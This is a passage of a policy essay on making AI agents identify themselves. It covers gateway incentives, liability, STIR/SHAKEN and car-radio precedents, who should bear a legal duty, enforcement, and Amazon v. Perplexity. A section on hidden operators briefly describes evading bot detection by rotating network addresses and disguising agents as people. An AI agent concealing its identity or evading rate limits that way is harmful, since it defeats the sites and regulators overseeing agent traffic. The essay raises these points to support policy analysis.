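Cloudflare is one possible chokepoint for AI agents. More than 20% of the web sits behind it, according to the company's own account, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. It now wants every bot to identify itself verifiably and declare why it is visiting.

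Suppose an operator earns $10,000 a year from agents whose visits are spread evenly over the web. If it doesn't sign, it risks losing only $10 a year at a site with 0.1% of those visits. At a gateway in front of 20% of the web, it risks losing $2,000, far more than signing costs.

But that operator would also accept any other condition costing less than $2,000, such as an access fee or a restriction that favours the gateway's partners. Cloudflare has commercial interests here because it is also building tools for publishers to sell access to their content. An open standard somewhat limits a gateway's power to impose such conditions, because an operator can use the same signing system at every gateway. Defaults work largely because few people change them, so letting site owners change this one helps less than it seems to.

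A gateway could begin with a milder rule that rejects unsigned requests only when they use the name of an operator that has promised to sign everything, so honest non-participants would lose nothing. Ozment and Schechter suggest publishing such promises in a secure version of the internet's address directory, where any recipient could look them up.

### Liability and insurance

Operators may ignore a protocol because other people bear most of the harm it prevents. Suppose each agent's clashes cost its operator $1,000 a year and outsiders another $2,000. If the operator has to compensate the outsiders, its possible saving triples, and the two-sided protocol's critical mass falls from 31% to about 10%. Under the one-sided protocol, participating still saves $420 at full adoption, so no operator has a reason to leave.

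A court, a statute or a marketplace's contract could also reduce liability for operators that can show they participated. Suppose participants owe outsiders only half of the damage. The first operator to join the two-sided protocol then pays $2,300 a year, including the cost of joining, compared with $3,000 if it stays out, so it has no need to wait for others to join. However, its victims receive $1,000 less from it, while its lone participation prevents no clashes.

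The reduction should therefore depend on what the agent did, not only on what its operator installed. Signed logs could show whether the agent announced its edit, waited for replies, or ignored a warning. This evidence may put off operators that expect to be at fault.

Insurers can offer participants lower premiums without any change in the law, but only if participation reduces claims. At 10% adoption, the two-sided protocol would reduce an insurer's expected payments to outsiders by $192 per participant, so a much larger discount would lose money on that policy. An insurer that covers many operators could afford a larger discount, because each new participant also reduces claims against the others it insures. But it would also face more risk from a single faulty update that made thousands of insured agents cause damage on the same day.

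An operator could instead promise to pay for any damage its agents cause. This promise would be expensive for a careless operator, so making it could signal quality. Existing cyber warranties are a poor model. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "economics of security"*, quotes an analysis that found most of them seem to cover only repairs to the device, so a careless seller can afford to offer the same warranty as a careful one.

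### Operators who gain by staying hidden

These incentives suit operators that stay out because of cost or uncertainty. An operator that earns $5,000 a year by copying competitors' prices has another reason to stay out. Participating would let those competitors recognise and block it, so it would lose that $5,000 on top of the $300 cost of participating.

An operator that shops want to keep out gains nothing from the better access offered to signed agents. Limiting the request rate of unsigned visitors slows the operator down, but it can spread its requests over many network addresses. With 50 addresses, copying 100,000 pages takes less than six hours instead of nearly 12 days with one. The limit then adds the cost of renting addresses, which the operator will pay as long as the copying remains profitable.

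A $300 rebate or the $310 guarantee would replace only a small fraction of $5,000. The operator might accept the money for one honest agent while running the others in disguise. It can also switch off a default or choose software marketed as able to get past bot detection.

Liability can make hiding more attractive. Suppose an operator's agents cause $2,000 in damage to outsiders. An operator that signs its requests receives the 50% reduction in liability and pays $1,000, while a hidden operator with a 10% chance of being traced expects to pay $200. Signing lowers expected liability only if the chance of tracing a hidden operator exceeds 50%.

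Incentives to sign can still hurt hidden operators indirectly, because as more honest agents sign, sites can restrict unsigned agents while turning away fewer harmless ones. But the operators with the most to hide will try hardest to make their agents look like people.

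## When a legal duty is needed and how to design one

Operators that profit from hiding will turn down any reward smaller than their profit. The remaining option is a mandate, which is a legal duty to adopt a protocol, either for all agents or for some uses. Mandates take years to pass and are hard to correct, so they make sense only where less burdensome measures fail. Four tests help identify those cases.

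1. Does one participant gain anything alone? If not, adoption needs a push to reach critical mass, but the push can be temporary.
2. Do non-participants get the benefit free? If so, adoption tends to stop partway, and the support has to be permanent.
3. Can a gatekeeper refuse non-participants? A shop, repository or payment company that can turn them away can impose the protocol itself.
4. Are the most dangerous operators the likeliest to abstain? If so, a high adoption share is weak evidence of safety.

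The case for a law is strongest when non-participants free-ride or cause most of the damage, and no gatekeeper can keep them out. Failing the first test is a weaker reason for a law, because a guarantee or a default setting might be enough to prompt adoption.

| Test | Identification | Intent signalling | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for a lone participant | Some, if sites check signatures | Almost none | None from a convention that others ignore |
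| Free benefit for non-participants | Little | Yes, they can listen silently | Yes, they can insist while others yield |
| Gatekeeper | Often, unless the agent passes for a person | In a repository or marketplace | Wherever a lock or queue controls access |
| Dangerous operators abstain | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Best use of a law | Risky actions | Shared systems without a gatekeeper | Choosing one rule where nobody owns the resource |

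Identification does well on the first three tests. A lone signer protects its name from impostors and may get into sites that block unproven agents, while an operator that doesn't sign gets neither benefit. But a fraudster has the most to lose by signing, and its agent may look like a customer's browser. A law won't make the fraudster sign either, but it can get nearly all the honest operators to sign. In the earlier example, an unsigned agent was probably harmful only once about 95% of harmless agents signed. Incentives may never raise signing to that level, but a legal duty might, at least for actions such as opening an account, where a site can ask every visitor for some kind of proof.

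Intent signalling looks like a better candidate for a law on the first two tests, since a lone announcer gains nothing and silent agents can exploit what they hear. But most of the clashes it prevents happen in places where an owner can require announcements. A repository's host, for example, can demand one before accepting an edit and see immediately whether it arrived. A law is more useful where nobody has that control. If agents schedule car charging in thousands of homes and all pick the same cheap hour, the local cable may overload, and the network company can't easily cut off the homes whose agents announced nothing.

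If a shared resource has an owner, the owner can resolve conflicts with a lock, which works even if no agent cooperates. If there is no owner, a law helps mainly by choosing a rule. For example, countries require drivers to keep to one side of the road, but drivers comply mostly because the other side is dangerous. The rule also needs a penalty when participants yield and non-participants gain by refusing to, as in the test machine example.

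### Signed phone calls

The closest precedent for a duty to sign is STIR/SHAKEN, a system American phone companies use to vouch for the number on a caller ID display. Fraudsters often fake that number. In 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to use the system, and the largest had to comply by mid-2021.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, explains the mechanism in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. Grade A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means it knows only the customer, and grade C means it vouches for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result when deciding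 whether to block or label the call. Unlike Web Bot Auth, where anyone with a web address can sign, this system issues certificates only to approved companies, and a governing body sets the conditions for revoking them.

More than five years after the first deadline, only 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company, and 33.8% had grade A, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). These were the highest figures TransNexus had recorded, but it sells signing software and counts calls that its customers receive, so they may not represent the whole country.

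Many signatures are lost along the way because they travel only over internet-based phone networks, so one older link in a call's path is enough to remove them. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some providers use older links to hide who signed a call. Small carriers are a large part of the problem. TNS (2025), which sells robocall detection, reported that 84% of traffic between the top carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from smaller ones.

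The TRACED Act left this gap open by excusing companies that rely on older networks until a suitable protocol is both "developed" and "reasonably available", according to *FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*. Companies that benefit from the excuse have little reason to speed up work on the protocol. The FCC has proposed to conclude that suitable protocols now exist and to set a deadline.

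Signed calls can also be fraudulent. TransNexus classed 1.6% of grade A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of grade B and 7.8% of grade C, so lower grades did go with a higher share of robocalls. But grade A is so common that about 39% of the graded robocalls still had it. The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave grade A to 71% of the calls they signed.

These companies grade their own customers and earn more when those customers make more calls. One analysis the FCC cites traced 80% of the problem calls it examined to 25 carriers. The FCC's database lists 10,872 companies, so a regulator could get 99% of them to sign honestly and barely reduce the fraud if those 25 were not among them.

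In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules aimed at those few carriers. Phone companies would have to investigate the companies that send them calls and refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. The current rule requires phone companies to know who sends them calls but lets each choose its own methods, and the FCC concluded that some had not taken even basic steps. In one case, investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to the same provider, but other companies kept carrying its traffic.

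### The withdrawn rule on car radios

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, proposed that all new cars and light trucks broadcast their position and speed to one another. A car could then warn its driver about another car that cameras and radar can't detect because it is hidden behind a building.

NHTSA's argument closely matched the two-sided model of adoption. A manufacturer gains nothing by fitting a radio if no other cars have one, so each would wait for the rest and the market would fail. NHTSA expected the equipment to cost roughly $135 to $300 a car. It expected the equipment to save about 1,000 or more lives a year, but only decades later, when nearly all cars had it.

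Carmakers behaved much as predicted. General Motors fitted the radios to one Cadillac model in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would start introducing them in 2021, but paused the plan in 2019, citing a lack of commitment from the rest of the industry and doubts about the radio band.

Those doubts proved justified, because the FCC, not NHTSA, controlled the band. In 2020 the FCC gave more than half of it to Wi-Fi and reserved the rest for a newer kind of car radio, which can't communicate with the kind NHTSA had planned around. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, citing these changes and its need for more evidence on the newer radios. The withdrawal is not evidence against NHTSA's reasoning about network effects. In 2024 the transport department published a plan for voluntary deployment and the FCC completed its rules for the newer radios, but neither requires carmakers to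 install them.

Even if NHTSA had finished its rule requiring radios in new cars, the benefit would have come slowly. If new cars replaced 6% of the fleet each year, 30% of cars would have radios after five years, but both cars would have one in only 9% of encounters. Operators can update hosted AI agents overnight, so a mandate for them could avoid most of this delay.

The two cases illustrate opposite mistakes. Congress imposed the phone rule with a large gap that fraudsters found, but investigators still gained signatures on about half of calls. NHTSA tied its proposed rule to one technology that depended on another agency's decision, and after nearly seven years it had no rule.

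### Who should bear the duty

A law could put the duty on the developer, the operator, the website or the host (the cloud company or platform on which the agent runs).

| Bearer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the protocol once for many operators | Can't control modified copies of open software |
| Operator | Holds the keys and decides what is switched on | May be tiny, abroad or impossible to find |
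| Website | Is easy to find and can refuse access | Often can't tell an agent from a person |
| Host | Already bills its customers, so can identify them | Has no role when an agent runs on a user's own computer |

Placing a legal duty on only one group is not enough. In the earlier example, 80% of agents supported the protocol, but it worked in only 24% of encounters. Perfect compliance with a duty on developers alone would raise that 24% to 30%. If the law brought support by developers, activation by operators and use by counterparts to 95% each, the protocol would work in about 86% of encounters.

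A sensible division of duties would require developers to include the protocol, operators to keep it on and protect their keys, and sites that offer risky services to check what they receive. Hosts could keep records of who rents their machines. If each party has a separate duty, a regulator can tell which one failed.

Under the phone rules, a company may pay someone else to do the technical work of signing, but it must choose the grades itself and use its own certificate. An AI agent's operator could likewise hire a signing service while remaining responsible for what its agent does.

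### Which agents, and from when

A legal duty that covers every agent would apply even to a student's script that reads the weather forecast. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose stricter requirements for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

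Tying the duty to actions is also practical, because a bank that checks everyone who opens an account doesn't have to guess which applicants are agents. It works less well against harm that builds up from many harmless-looking actions, such as copying a whole site page by page, so rate limits are a better tool in those cases.

Exemptions need the same care, because harmful operators can restructure to qualify for them. If exempt operators cause 10% of the harm and a duty prevents 80% of the rest, total harm falls by 72%. If operators responsible for half of the other 90% first restructure to qualify, it falls by only 36%. An exemption for agents that can't spend money or change other people's files is safer than one for small companies, since a fraudster can easily set up a small company. Any exemption granted until better technology is available should have an end date, which the exemption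 for older phone networks lacked.

Deadlines for agents can be months apart, but their order matters. Sites should first be able to check signatures, then operators should have to sign, and after that sites should have to refuse unsigned requests for the risky actions. Requiring refusal first shuts out honest agents. The duty to sign has little force, though, if refusal is required only much later. Phone companies, for example, had to start signing calls in 2021, but the FCC proposed a ban on accepting unsigned internet-based calls only in 2026.

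### How regulators could find breaches

Phone investigators trace a suspicious call by asking each company in turn where it got the call, until they reach the source. This is called traceback. For an AI agent, the chain might run from the shop to the payment company, then to the host and the operator. Traceback works only if everyone in the chain keeps records and is required to answer. Regulators could also send test requests through an operator's own product and check whether they arrive signed. This would catch the kind of wrong setting that stopped the Army's helicopters from transmitting.

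Better tracing lowers the fine needed to make signing cheaper than hiding. The earlier operator, whose agents cause $2,000 of damage to outsiders, pays $1,000 if it signs and the full $2,000 if it hides and someone traces it. For this operator, the fine for hiding must exceed $8,000 if the chance of tracing is 10%, but only $500 if the chance is 40%. For the operator that gives up $5,300 a year by participating, the fine must exceed $53,000 at 10% and $13,250 at 40%.

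Small companies can go bankrupt instead of paying a large fine, and their owners can start again under another name. The threat of losing access to hosts and payment companies may therefore deter operators more than a fine. Such a ban needs an appeals process, since a mistaken one could close an honest business in a day.

### Where the law on agents stands in late 2026

American standards work is still at the planning stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose guidance is mostly voluntary, asked basic questions about how organisations should identify agents, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's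 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which also describes a planned project to demonstrate possible answers. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI), has a summary of the comments, and NIST is still seeking views on the project's scope and form.

NIST's work concentrates on agents inside organisations, where an employer can issue and withdraw credentials. Fisher (2026) writes in *Back to the Future* that consumer agents are harder. People often give an agent their own password, and the website may then be unable to distinguish the agent from its user. Standards for giving such agents their own credentials are at an early stage. Fisher adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The same applies to a legal duty, since a law that makes signing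 inconvenient for shoppers would push them towards agents that log in as their users.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, could give governments a common text on trust in agents. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the ITU's standards arm as one of several bodies working on AI. ITU recommendations are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law, so an ITU standard wouldn't create a legal duty by itself.

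Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots to mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks.

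Under the EU rule, an agent that phones a restaurant would have to disclose that it is an AI to whoever answers. If the same agent books a table through the restaurant's website, it deals only with software, and the duty doesn't clearly apply. None of these laws requires an agent to sign its web requests or announce its plans to other agents.

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Without a legal duty for agents to identify themselves, Amazon tried to use computer-crime law against one that didn't. The agent was the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction.

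The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or its California counterpart.

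The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the appeals judges.

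Rijo goes too far in describing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar." The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under two laws, on the facts before them. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its operator's servers and contacts the shop from there. Amazon can also set rules in its terms of service and block agents by technical means, as it did with Meta's Muse in September.

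Under the reasoning in this case, a statute that required "whoever accesses a website" to disclose the use of an agent could put the duty on the shopper instead of the company that designed the agent to stay anonymous. It would be safer for the statute to name the operator. A disclosure law could also be much narrower than the law Amazon relied on, since it could require agents to be identified without making an unwelcome visit a computer crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of that law (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

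### Objections to a mandate

#### It would fix an immature standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and it has competitors. One of them, DNSid, would tie an agent's lasting identity to a web domain, and its designers have submitted it to the internet's main standards body, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). A law that named Web Bot Auth today might force operators to keep its gaps, such as having no way to revoke stolen keys. The car-radio proposal shows how badly a rule can fare when the technology it covers changes.

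Lawmakers could instead specify the result, for example that a site must be able to confirm which company is responsible for a payment request and whether its key is still valid. A regulator would then keep a list of accepted formats. The FCC similarly treats particular versions of the phone standards as a minimum. But if sites may choose among several formats, operators could all comply and still be unable to communicate. At least one format therefore has to be compulsory for every site the duty covers.

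Flanagan finds that the standards groups directly duplicate each other's work less than one would expect from their number, which makes eventual agreement more likely. For now, this objection is strong enough to rule out a general duty to sign. It is weaker for payments and new accounts, where companies already check identity and a mistake does far more harm.

#### It would build a surveillance system

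A register that links agents to people could reveal what those people buy, read and ask about. Hadfield and colleagues propose giving each agent a pseudonymous identifier that a third-party registry could connect to a responsible person. The registry would release sensitive details only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. Each shop would normally see a different identifier, as with the per-site user codes described earlier.

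This protects people from shops better than from governments. Due process offers little protection where courts don't restrain the police, and in any country a registry that holds the links is an attractive target for hackers. A duty limited to companies that run agents commercially would avoid collecting most of the dangerous information. Someone who runs a personal agent could use an anonymous credential for low-risk visits.

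Identity rules also tend to require more data over time. STIR/SHAKEN began as a way to check phone numbers, but the FCC's 2026 proposal would require phone companies to record the citizenship of their suppliers' owners and managers and collect copies of their identity documents. The FCC acknowledges that, without safeguards, compulsory collection of sensitive data can create new risks. A law on agents should therefore list what data a registry may hold and when the registry must delete it.

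#### It would burden small developers

A duty to sign would be hardest on hobbyists, who can't spread the work over many agents. The low signing rate among small phone carriers suggests the work is an obstacle, although some of them may prefer not to sign. Hosts could remove most of this work by offering signatures as a standard feature, as many web hosts now do with encryption. Hadfield and colleagues would also leave checks optional and match them to the risk, so many encounters would need no identification.

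They think their system could start without new legislation, with companies using existing and proposed standards. That is a good way to find out what works before anyone compels small developers to use the system. Voluntary adoption won't reach operators that want to stay hidden, and they are the main reason for a mandate.

#### Operators abroad would ignore it

A country can't easily fine a company with no office or assets there, but it can control some of the points through which that company does business. Phone calls from abroad enter the American network through a US gateway company, which has its own legal duties. In November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar three Chinese carriers from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

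Payment companies and large marketplaces could do the same job for agents by refusing unsigned orders, wherever the operator is based. A foreign operator that wants to sell to a country's shoppers or buy from its shops would have to comply. An operator that only reads public pages through rented home connections would not have to comply, and neither would someone running a modified open-weight model on a private computer. A site still needs rate limits, locks and confirmations against them, because these work without anyone's cooperation.
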